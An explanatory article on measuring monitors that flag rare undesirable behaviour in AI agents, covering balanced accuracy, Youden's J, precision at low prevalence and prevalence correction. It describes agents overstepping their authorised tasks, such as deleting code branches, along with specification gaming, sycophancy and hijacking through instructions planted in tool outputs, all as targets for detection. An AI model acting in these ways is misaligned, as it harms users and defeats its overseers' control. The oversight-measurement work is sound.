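# Measuring Classifiers That Flag Rare Undesirable Behaviour in AI Agents

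## What does a monitor of agent behaviour classify, and how are its errors counted?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones. A monitor is a classifier that reads a record of what the agent did and either flags it as undesirable or lets it pass. Undesirable behaviour is anything the agent's operator does not want, such as a traffic controller holding up a full lane or a coding assistant deleting a database. The monitor can make two kinds of mistake: missing bad behaviour and flagging harmless behaviour. Medicine and machine learning have long had measures for such tests, but bad behaviour by agents is usually rare, and a measure that works well when half the cases are bad may mislead when only one in 500 is.

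### What the monitor judges

Monitors exist for two kinds of agent. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each moment it selects an action based on the state of its environment, which then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which maps states to actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. An agent built on a large language model (LLM) works through tools. The model calls a tool, such as a mail client, file system or web browser, and receives the output as text. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) represents each step of an LLM agent's run as the tool's name, the arguments of the call and the observation the tool returned. The whole sequence of steps in one run is a trajectory, or session.

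The smallest thing a monitor can judge is a single state-action pair. Carmel and Katz (2023) judge single pairs for three agents in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*. Aurora controls how fast a computer sends packets into a network, and it misbehaves when it slows down while the network shows almost no delay or loss. A traffic-light agent misbehaves when it gives the green light to empty lanes while cars fill the others. An agent that plays the game Snake misbehaves when it turns away from the apple it was heading for, with no obstacle nearby. A single pair is enough in these cases because the state contains the information needed to judge the action. For example, Aurora's state includes measurements from the last ten time steps.

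A single step by an LLM agent often can't be judged out of context. For example, the command to delete a remote code branch looks the same whether the user asked for the deletion or the agent seriously overreached. Monitors that judge steps therefore usually take some of the history as input too. In AlignmentCheck, one such monitor tested by Abbasi and colleagues, an LLM receives the original request and everything the agent has done so far, and judges whether the newest action serves some purpose other than the user's.

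A step-level verdict also records when the misbehaviour began. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) mark the first step at which a coding agent departs from its authorised task. They criticise earlier agent-safety benchmarks for attaching one label to a completed run, because that label doesn't distinguish a monitor that flags at step 8, in time to intervene, from one that flags at step 48, when the flag is useful only to investigators.

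Still, some misbehaviour can't easily be located in a single step. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a benchmark for LLM-based monitors, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask for one verdict on a complete solution or trajectory. Their categories include sycophancy, where a model bends its answer towards what the user seems to want. They suggest that sycophancy tends to spread through a text rather than appear in one passage.

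A monitor's error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is counted per step or per session. Under AlignmentCheck's released rule, the monitor judges every step and flags the session if it flags any step. Suppose such a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps and its mistakes are independent. A harmless session of 13 steps, about the average length in StepShield, then goes unflagged with probability 0.98¹³, or about 0.77, so the monitor flags about 23% of harmless sessions of that length. The figure is lower if mistakes cluster in the same sessions. The unit also affects how rare bad behaviour is. If one 13-step session in 500 is bad and each bad session contains one bad step, only one step in 6,500 is bad.

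### Where the labels come from

Counting a monitor's errors requires comparing its verdicts with a separate set of verdicts, called labels. The simplest source of labels is a written rule. For Aurora, Carmel and Katz labelled a state-action pair undesirable if the agent lowered its sending rate when latency was very low and the ratio of sent to received packets was below 1.2 in all ten recent measurements. Such a rule is consistent and easy to apply, but it covers only the problems its author thought of. Carmel and Katz argue that engineers often cannot write down what is wrong in general, though an expert can still mark particular pairs as good or bad.

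Human reviewers can handle cases that no rule anticipates, but they disagree with one another. For StepShield, four annotators with a background in security engineering reviewed every trajectory, and a senior colleague settled disputes. Their agreement on where the agent went wrong was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yang and colleagues set a stricter condition for specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in a task to look successful without solving it. They kept that label only where two domain experts agreed that it applied. This condition gives fewer mislabelled positives but leaves out the doubtful cases that a monitor would encounter in ordinary use.

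Labels can also come from daily work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, collected 52 cases in which its coding agent had overstepped what the user wanted, according to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In each case an employee had refused the action, or someone had flagged it afterwards. These mistakes have the considerable advantage of being real rather than staged. But users approve 93% of the permission prompts they see, and Anthropic says that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention. The collection therefore probably misses some bad actions that nobody refused or flagged.

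The last common source of labels is a benchmark's own check. AgentDojo, a benchmark for LLM agents, plants hostile instructions in the output of tools and then tests automatically whether the attacker achieved their goal. Abbasi and colleagues used that result to label recorded AgentDojo runs. The check is objective, but it does not always show whether the attack caused the outcome. Some attacks aim only to stop the agent from finishing its task, and AgentDojo labels these runs as compromised whenever the task is unfinished, even if the agent failed for unrelated reasons. Such attacks account for 101 of the 2,294 compromised runs in the study.

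The label is itself a measurement that can be wrong, and Yang and colleagues name the lack of fully verifiable labels as a central difficulty of the field. Labelling mistakes distort the results more when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose one session in 500 is bad, and reviewers find all of those but also mistakenly mark one in every 1,000 harmless sessions as bad. About a third of the "bad" sessions in the resulting test set are then harmless, and a monitor that correctly lets them pass is scored as having missed bad sessions.

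### From a score to a flag

Many monitors give each case a score, higher for more suspicious behaviour, and flag every case that scores at or above a threshold someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more of the bad cases but also flags more of the harmless ones. The same monitor can therefore seem strict or lax depending on the threshold, even though changing the threshold does not affect how well the scores separate bad cases from harmless ones.

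Abbasi and colleagues set their main threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores that bad trajectories received in the training data, so it flagged 80% of those trajectories. A threshold set this way guarantees that detection rate only on the data used to set it. On new trajectories from the same benchmark, one of their detectors, a neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls, caught only 68% of the bad ones.

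An LLM that answers only yes or no has no visible threshold, but its instructions similarly affect how readily it flags behaviour. Anthropic, for example, tells the fast first stage of its classifier to err on the side of blocking. A slower second stage then re-examines whatever the first stage flags.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an operator's agents run 100,000 sessions, of which 200 are bad. A monitor flags 90% of the bad sessions and 2% of the harmless ones. Every session then falls into one of the four cells of a table called a confusion matrix.

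| | Monitor flags | Monitor lets pass | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Bad sessions (positives)** | 180 true positives | 20 false negatives | 200 |
| **Harmless sessions (negatives)** | 1,996 false positives | 97,804 true negatives | 99,800 |
| **Total** | 2,176 | 97,824 | 100,000 |

"Positive" here means, as in medicine, that the condition the test looks for is present. A false negative is a miss, and a false positive is a false alarm. The basic measures are all ratios of the counts of true and false positives and negatives.

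| Measure | Definition | In the example | Sessions it draws on |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Recall | Share of positives that the monitor flags | 180 / 200 = 0.90 | Bad only |
| Specificity | Share of negatives that it lets pass | 97,804 / 99,800 = 0.98 | Harmless only |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of negatives that it flags | 1,996 / 99,800 = 0.02 | Harmless only |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are positive | 180 / 2,176 = 0.083 | Both |
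| Prevalence (π) | Share of all cases that are positive | 200 / 100,000 = 0.002 | Both |

The names of these measures vary by field. Recall is also called the true-positive rate (TPR), and medical writers call recall sensitivity and precision the positive predictive value. The miss rate in Yang and colleagues and the false-negative rate in Anthropic's account are both 1 minus recall, here 0.10. Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate. Prevalence, or the base rate, describes the sessions, not the monitor.

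Recall is calculated only from the bad sessions, in the top row of the confusion matrix, and the false-positive rate only from the harmless sessions, in the row below. Neither depends on the ratio of bad sessions to harmless ones. Precision does, because it is calculated from a column, which includes flagged sessions from both classes. Here the monitor flags 180 bad sessions and 1,996 harmless ones. About eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms, even though the monitor flags only 2% of harmless sessions, because harmless sessions are so much more common.

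If the agents improve so that only 100 of the 100,000 sessions are bad, the same monitor catches 90 of them, so its recall is still 0.90. It raises 1,998 false alarms among the 99,900 harmless sessions, so its false-positive rate is still 0.02. But its precision falls from 0.083 to 90 / 2,088, or 0.043. The same contrast is standard in medicine. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity as generally stable for a given test, while predictive values shift with the prevalence of the disease. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is similarly stable, but plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, shifts with prevalence.

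A rate within one class depends on which cases the class contains, though not on how many. One detector in Abbasi and colleagues' study flagged hard negatives, which are harmless runs that resemble an attack, more than three times as often as ordinary harmless runs. Raising the share of hard negatives among the harmless runs in a test set would therefore raise that detector's false-positive rate, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

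### What operators do with the flags

One use of a monitor is to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. The obvious method, counting flags, fails when the behaviour is rare: 2,176 flags in 100,000 sessions suggest a rate of 2.2%, eleven times the true 0.2%. If recall and the false-positive rate are known, simple algebra repairs the estimate. The flagged share q is made up of true and false positives,

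q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

and solving for prevalence gives

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With q = 0.02176, this gives (0.02176 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.002, the right answer. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the operator had estimated that rate as 0.019 instead of 0.020, the formula would have given 313 bad sessions instead of 200.

Another use is to choose sessions for people to read. Precision then determines the workload, since reviewers must read 2,176 flagged sessions to find 180 bad ones. Abbasi and colleagues assume this arrangement. Their detectors score each session once, after it has finished, and an alert sends it to an analyst. Because the session is already over, recall measures the share of attacks discovered afterwards, not the harm prevented.

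To prevent harm, the monitor has to act before the agent does. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier judges shell commands, web requests and other risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces this as the standard setting on four of the company's plans. A false alarm causes limited disruption, because the agent receives a refusal and can look for another route. The system stops the agent and calls for a human only after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session. A miss lets the action run, and some actions, such as a mass deletion, cannot be undone.

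A monitor can also be used in training. Carmel and Katz fit a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, to their labelled state-action pairs. They then train the agent again, reducing its reward whenever the tree classifies a pair as undesirable. With a modifier of 0.5, for example, a positive reward is halved and a negative one doubled. The share of undesirable behaviour fell by around 60% for Aurora, 89% for the traffic lights and 93% for Snake. Average reward fell only in Snake, by about 1.5%. The monitor's errors affect what the agent learns, because a false alarm penalises a harmless action and a miss leaves the reward for an undesirable one unchanged.

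## Why is balanced accuracy preferred to plain accuracy when bad behaviour is rare?

In the running example, the monitor classifies 97,984 of 100,000 sessions correctly, so its plain accuracy is 97.98%. A program that never flags anything misclassifies only the 200 bad sessions, so its accuracy is 99.8%. An operator who chose by accuracy would therefore replace the monitor with this program, even though the monitor catches 90% of bad sessions and the program catches none.

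Accuracy gives this result because it weights each class by its size. In terms of prevalence π, recall (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR),

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR).

Plain accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, with weights of 0.002 and 0.998 in the running example. If the monitor's recall fell from 0.90 to zero, its accuracy would drop by only 0.18 percentage points. To be more accurate than a program that never flags anything, the monitor must catch more bad sessions than it raises false alarms. At a recall of 0.90 it catches 180 bad sessions, so it must raise fewer than 180 false alarms among the 99,800 harmless sessions, which is a false-positive rate below about 0.18%.

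Classifiers trained on real data can also end up predicting the common class every time. Weihs and Buschfeld (2021), in *Combining Prediction and Interpretation in Decision Trees (PrInDT)*, studied when children in Singapore and England leave out subject pronouns, as in "Play with them" for "I play with them". The pronoun was missing in 528 of their 6,146 cases. They fitted a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups and predicts the more common class in each group. Even in a group where 20% of the pronouns were missing, more than twice the overall rate, most were present, so the tree predicted a pronoun there, as it did in every other group. It never identified a missing pronoun, but its accuracy was 0.914. Its balanced accuracy was 0.5.

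### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Balanced accuracy gives recall and specificity equal weight, however rare the positives are:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + (1 − FPR)) / 2.

The monitor in the running example scores (0.90 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.94, and the program that never flags scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.50. Flagging everything or flagging at random also scores 0.50. For instance, a monitor that flags a random 30% of sessions has a recall of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.70, which average to 0.50.

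Youden's J is the same measure on a different scale:

J = TPR − FPR = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

J is 0.88 for the monitor and 0 for the program that never flags. A perfect monitor has a J of 1. A negative J means the monitor flags harmless sessions at a higher rate than bad ones, so reversing its outputs would improve it. J increases linearly with balanced accuracy, so the two always rank monitors in the same order.

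W. J. Youden proposed J in 1950 to rate diagnostic tests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also credits C. S. Peirce, who published a note in 1884 on measuring the success of predictions. *The balanced accuracy and its posterior distribution* (Brodersen et al., 2010) calculates how probable each possible value of balanced accuracy is, given the test results.

Neither measure depends on prevalence, π, as long as the monitor's behaviour within each class stays the same. Both use only recall and the false-positive rate, each of which is calculated within a single class. Accuracy does depend on π, and it approaches specificity as bad behaviour becomes rarer.

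| Prevalence | Accuracy of the monitor | Accuracy of never flagging | Balanced accuracy of the monitor | Balanced accuracy of never flagging |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.940 | 0.500 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.972 | 0.900 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.2% | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

When half the sessions are bad, accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal. Below a prevalence of about 2.2%, accuracy favours never flagging.

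### Comparing models by how often they misbehave

Independence from prevalence is useful only if the measure also captures something an operator needs. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper mainly by Meta researchers, that J meets this condition when developers compare models. A developer runs several models on the same prompts and has a judge, often another LLM, classify each response for some behaviour, such as violating a safety policy. The share of responses the judge flags is the measured prevalence of that behaviour.

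A developer chooses a judge by testing candidates on a set of labelled responses, which Collot and colleagues call a golden set. These sets are rarely balanced, because rare violations are expensive to collect and nobody knows the labels while assembling the set. Balancing the set by discarding common cases would waste expensive labels. If the metric used to compare judges changes with the prevalence of violations, the developer's choice may depend on how the golden set was assembled.

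Collot and colleagues write x for the true prevalence of a behaviour in one model's responses and y for the prevalence the judge measures:

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x).

This is the equation for the flagged share from the previous section, with new letters. If the true prevalence in two models differs by Δx, the judge measures a difference of

Δy = (TPR − FPR) × Δx = J × Δx.

The measured difference is therefore the true difference multiplied by J. Suppose one agent misbehaves in 0.2% of its sessions and another in 0.4%. The monitor in the running example flags 2.176% of the first agent's sessions and 2.352% of the second's. The measured difference is 0.176 percentage points, or 88% of the true difference. If J were 0, the monitor would on average flag both agents at the same rate, and if J were negative, it would flag the agent that misbehaves more often at a lower rate.

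Collot and colleagues checked the argument with 100,000 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had five models, with true prevalences drawn at random between 1% and 50%, and three judges, each with a recall and a false-positive rate drawn between 0 and 1. They defined the best judge as the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order, then counted how often each of four measures, calculated on a simulated golden set, would have selected that judge. Two of the measures were F1, which combines precision and recall, and macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes.

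| Measure used to choose the judge | Chose the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Choosing judges by accuracy lost about twice as much ranking quality as choosing them by balanced accuracy, and choosing by F1 lost nearly three times as much. The sample sizes are 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples in the paper's main text, but 2,000 of each in its appendix. This discrepancy probably doesn't affect the conclusion, since balanced accuracy stayed ahead when Collot and colleagues varied each size from 25 to 51,000. A bigger limitation is that the simulated judges had random recall and false-positive rates, which makes half of them worse than chance. Developers usually choose among judges that all work reasonably well,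 so the choice of measure may matter less in practice than in the simulation.

### Behaviour rarer than in the simulation

The simulated models also misbehaved far more often than the agents in the running example. Their prevalences were never below 1%, and any two models differed by about 16 percentage points on average. Collot and colleagues did test a "very rare" setting, with prevalences from 0.5% to 5%, but those were prevalences in the golden set, not in the models. The ranking loss from choosing a judge by accuracy more than doubled between the balanced and the very rare setting, while the loss from choosing by balanced accuracy rose only slightly. This is good evidence that balanced accuracy copes with an unbalanced golden set, but it doesn't establish whether the judge with the highest J is also the best one for comparing models that seldom misbehave.

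It depends on chance variation, which J leaves out. The share of sessions a monitor flags varies from sample to sample, with a variance of y(1 − y)/n for n sessions. To detect a given small difference in true prevalence, an operator therefore needs a number of sessions proportional to

y(1 − y) / J².

A higher J makes the measured difference larger, but a higher y makes that difference noisier as long as y is below one half. When bad behaviour is rare, y consists almost entirely of false alarms.

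The monitor in the running example has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. A stricter monitor with a recall of 0.88 and no false positives has the same J, 0.88, and the same balanced accuracy, 0.94.

| True prevalence | Measured by the running monitor | Measured by the stricter monitor | Sessions the running monitor needs, relative to the stricter one |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 46.0% | 44.0% | 1.0 times |
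| 10% | 10.8% | 8.8% | 1.2 times |
| 1% | 2.88% | 0.88% | 3.2 times |
| 0.2% | 2.18% | 0.18% | 12 times |
| 0.02% | 2.02% | 0.018% | 112 times |

Two monitors with the same J are nearly interchangeable over most of the simulated range, but not when only 0.2% of sessions contain misbehaviour. For example, an operator might want to distinguish an agent that misbehaves in 0.15% of sessions from one that misbehaves in 0.25%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This would take about 430,000 sessions from each agent with the running monitor, 36,000 with the stricter one, and 31,000 with a perfect monitor.

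Balanced accuracy can be higher for the monitor that is worse for this purpose. A monitor with a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.001 has a balanced accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.94 for the running monitor. Yet at a prevalence of 0.2%, it needs less than a fifth as many sessions as the running monitor to detect the same difference.

Existing monitors can have much higher false-positive rates than these. One released monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 84.7% of attacked runs and 22.1% of the others, which gives a J of 0.63. If those rates held where 0.2% of sessions were bad, it would flag 22.2% of all sessions. Detecting a given difference between agents would then take about 16 times as many sessions as with the monitor in the running example.

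### Correcting the measured prevalence

The running monitor would flag 2% of sessions even if the agents never misbehaved. The same thing happens in medical testing. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) shows that the gap between observed and true prevalence depends mostly on specificity when a disease is rare and mostly on sensitivity when it is common.

The formula that turned 2,176 flags back into 200 bad sessions in the previous section corrects for this gap. In the letters used here, it is

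x = (y − FPR) / J.

Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) includes it among the corrections for LLM judges. It fails when J is 0 because, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, a test that is equally likely to be positive for true cases and non-cases carries no information about how many true cases there are.

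Even when J is high, the corrected prevalence is sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. A small error ε in that rate shifts the corrected prevalence by about ε(1 − x)/J in the opposite direction, while the same error in recall shifts it by only about εx/J. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the first shift is 499 times as large as the second. If the operator put recall at 0.80 instead of 0.90, the formula would give 226 bad sessions instead of 200. If the operator put the false-positive rate at 0.022 instead of 0.020, the formula would give −27.

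Impossible answers of this kind are a familiar problem in epidemiology. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) warn that the estimator often gives negative prevalences. They also object that it treats sensitivity and specificity as known exactly, although researchers must always estimate them from data.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take that uncertainty into account. In the notation used here, their variance for the corrected prevalence is

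[ y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + x² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / J²,

where n is the number of monitored sessions, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and bad sessions that people have labelled to measure the monitor's error rates. Suppose the operator monitors 100,000 sessions and has labels for 1,000 harmless and 100 bad ones. The term for the false-positive rate is then about 92 times the term for the monitored sessions and more than 5,000 times the term for recall. The corrected estimate of 0.2% has a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point, five times the estimate itself. To bring the margin down to 0.1 points, the operator would need about 97,000 labelled harmless sessions, even with unlimited monitored ones.

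An antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, faced this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* puts the test's specificity at 99.5%, with a 95% interval from 98.8% to 99.8%, so between 0.2% and 1.2% of uninfected people could have tested positive. The survey's revised estimate of prevalence, before weighting for demographics, was 1.2%. Two reanalyses gave ranges of 0% to 2.1% and 0.27% to 3.21%.

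If labels are this important, it may be better to use them directly. Lee and colleagues compare two uses of a fixed number of human labels: measuring a judge's error rates to correct its verdicts, and counting the positives in a random sample. In the running example, direct counting gives a variance about 13 times smaller than correcting the monitor, even if the monitor can read unlimited sessions. For the stricter monitor, which raises no false alarms, correction gives a variance about seven times smaller than direct counting. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven LLM judges was accurate enough for correction to outperform direct counting on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, but that GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

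If a monitor produces scores, the prevalence of bad behaviour can be estimated without classifying individual cases. In *Minimizing Uncertainty in Prevalence Estimates*, Patrone and Kearsley (2022) do this for medical tests. They count the share of measurements that fall in a chosen region and compare it with what probability models of the test predict, choosing the region that minimizes the variance of the estimate. The method needs good models of how scores are distributed in each class, which may be hard to obtain when there are few examples of bad behaviour.

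Comparing agents is also difficult because the monitor's error rates may differ from one agent to the next. Collot and colleagues assume that they don't, but acknowledge that LLM judges can favour outputs from related models. Small differences in error rates matter when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose a second agent misbehaves in only 0.1% of sessions, half as often as the agents in the running example, but the monitor flags 2.2% of its harmless sessions instead of 2%. The monitor then flags 2.29% of the second agent's sessions overall, compared with 2.18% for the first group, so the better agent looks worse.

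Fiedler found such a reversal with real models on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The LLM judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 21.8 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model separately gave an interval too wide to be useful, from 64 points behind to 35 points ahead. A method called PPI++ starts from the human labels for each model and gives the judge's verdicts less weight the less reliable they are. It correctly placed Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at 13.7 points.

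The correction is undefined for a monitor that flags no conversations, good or bad, because y and J are both zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a preprint from the company Lumivate, examined an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the system's LLM judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

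## Why can a monitor with high balanced accuracy still raise mostly false alarms?

The monitor in the running example has a balanced accuracy of 0.94, yet only 180 of its 2,176 flags are correct. A reviewer who opens a flagged session wants to know how likely it is to be bad. That probability is the monitor's precision. Unlike balanced accuracy, precision depends on how common bad sessions are.

### How precision depends on prevalence

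Bayes' theorem turns the probability that a bad session gets a flag into the probability that a flagged session is bad. It divides the share of sessions that are both bad and flagged by the total flagged share:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

For the running monitor, with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, the formula gives the following values.

| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per bad session caught | Balanced accuracy |
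|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 2.2 | 0.94 |
| 0.2% | 0.083 | 11 | 0.94 |
| 0.01% | 0.0045 | 222 | 0.94 |

The odds that a session is bad are the ratio of bad sessions to harmless ones. A flag multiplies these odds by TPR / FPR, which is 45 for this monitor. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the odds are 1 to 499 before a flag and 45 to 499, or about 1 to 11, after it. The flag is strong evidence, since a flagged session is about 41 times as likely to be bad as an average one, but its probability of being bad is still only about 8%. For half the flags to be right, TPR / FPR would have to be 499, which at a recall of 0.90 means a false-positive rate of about 0.18%. Below that same rate, the monitor also becomes more accurate than a program that never flags.

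Improving the monitor can therefore affect precision and balanced accuracy very differently. Perfect recall would raise its balanced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.99, but its precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Eliminating its false alarms instead would raise balanced accuracy only to 0.95, but precision to 100%. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a monitor with a balanced accuracy of 0.94 can have a precision as low as 1.6%, if it catches everything and flags 12% of harmless sessions, or as high as 100%, if it catches 88% and raises no false alarms.

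Only one in 6,500 single steps is bad, so a monitor with the same error rates that judged steps individually would have a precision of about 0.7%.

### The base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection

People often ignore the base rate when they interpret a test result, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Axelsson applies the same reasoning to intrusion detection systems, which search a computer system's records for signs of an attack.

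Stefan Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions, so the prevalence is 0.002%. Even a system that caught every intrusion and flagged only one in 100,000 harmless events would have a precision of 66%. With the same false-positive rate and a more realistic recall of 0.70, its precision would be 58%. If the site accepted 100 false alarms a day, a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms would be real.

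Balanced accuracy would be almost the same for these systems. At a recall of 0.70, cutting the false-positive rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 raises precision from 1.4% to 58%, but raises balanced accuracy only from 0.8495 to 0.85.

Axelsson imagined a site with a single security officer, who probably had other duties, and expected the officer to start ignoring alarms even when there was enough time to investigate them all. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. This evidence is indirect, but if people who review agent sessions react the same way, low precision will also reduce the number of bad sessions they find, because they will dismiss some correct flags.

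Axelsson then compared published test results with his target, a recall of 0.70 at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Several systems had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between one in ten and one in 1,000 of their alarms at his imaginary site would have been real. The best systems came close to the target, though he was unsure whether they would do as well outside the tests. He also assumed the prevalence rather than measuring it.

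His practical advice doesn't depend on the exact numbers. He recommended judging false alarms against the number of intrusions a system is expected to detect, not the number of false alarms it could raise. For the running monitor, this means reporting 11 false alarms per bad session caught instead of a false-positive rate of 2%.

### The costs behind balanced accuracy

A monitor whose flags are mostly wrong can still be worth having if missing a bad session is expensive enough. Let c_FN be the cost of a miss and c_FP the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of the monitor's errors, per session, is

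c_FN × π × (1 − TPR) + c_FP × (1 − π) × FPR.

Maximising balanced accuracy means minimising (1 − TPR) + FPR, where the two error rates have equal weight. In general this leads to the same choice as minimising cost only if the two rates have equal weight in the cost formula too, so that c_FN × π = c_FP × (1 − π), or

c_FN / c_FP = (1 − π) / π.

At a prevalence of 0.2%, an operator who chooses a monitor by balanced accuracy is acting as if one missed bad session mattered as much as 499 false alarms. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out that plain accuracy treats all errors as equally serious, which in criminal sentencing would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release.

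*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) derives the same result for medical tests. It shows that J weights false positives and false negatives equally only when half the population is ill, although Youden had written that his index treats false positives as no less undesirable than false negatives. In a made-up example with three possible thresholds, J was highest at the middle threshold whether 25% or 75% of people were ill. But J implicitly treated a miss as being as bad as three false alarms at 25%, and a false alarm as being as bad as three misses at 75%. When both errors counted equally, the highest threshold was best at 25% and the middle one at 75%.

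Smits objected that a decision-maker's view of errors should not change with prevalence. For example, an oncologist would hardly consider a missed lung cancer worse in women than in men because fewer women have the disease. The same objection applies to agents. If bad sessions fall from 0.2% to 0.1% of the total, balanced accuracy weights a miss as heavily as 999 false alarms instead of 499, even though each bad session does as much harm as before.

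The implied costs also determine which sessions the monitor should flag. If a session has probability p of being bad, flagging it costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average and letting it pass costs p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when p exceeds

c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 9%, and if it is 100 times as bad, 1%. With the weights implied by balanced accuracy, the threshold is π, so the rule is to flag every session that is more likely to be bad than the average session.

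A formula for the best achievable balanced accuracy leads to the same rule. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, work with the balanced error rate, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy. In the notation used here, the lowest possible balanced error rate is the average over all sessions of

½ × min{ p / π, (1 − p) / (1 − π) }.

Suppose a session has probability p of being bad, and the prevalence of bad sessions is π. Letting the session pass contributes half of p / π to the balanced error, and flagging it contributes half of (1 − p) / (1 − π). These are equal when p = π. If p is 0.3% and π is 0.2%, letting the session pass contributes 0.75 and flagging it contributes about 0.50, so the monitor should flag it to minimise balanced error, even though 997 of every 1,000 such sessions are harmless.

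Developers can end up using this rule without choosing it. Suppose they train a monitor on equal numbers of bad and harmless sessions and flag every session with a predicted probability of being bad above 50%. Elkan shows how to adjust a predicted probability to a new base rate, provided that the cases within each class stay the same. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a prediction of 50% from this monitor corresponds to a true probability of 0.2%, so the monitor flags every session whose true probability is above π. Even a prediction of 90% corresponds to only about 1.8%. Developers can also adopt the same weighting by convention. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, Ling and Sheng (2008) suggest that if the relative harm of the two errors is unknown, the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm can be set to the ratio of negatives to positives. At a prevalence of 0.2%,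 a miss then counts as much as 499 false alarms.

### Setting the threshold by cost or by reviewing time

An operator who roughly knows the real costs can use them instead. Suppose reviewing a flagged session costs $5, and finding a bad one prevents $500 of harm. The $5 is spent whether or not the session is bad, so a correct flag saves $495. The threshold for flagging is then 5 / (5 + 495), or 1%. Balanced accuracy would give the right threshold only if a missed bad session cost $2,500.

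Elkan warns that such calculations can easily go wrong if costs are measured from different baselines. In a well-known dataset of German loan applicants, the cost was 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of money in both cases, so the two costs should be equal.

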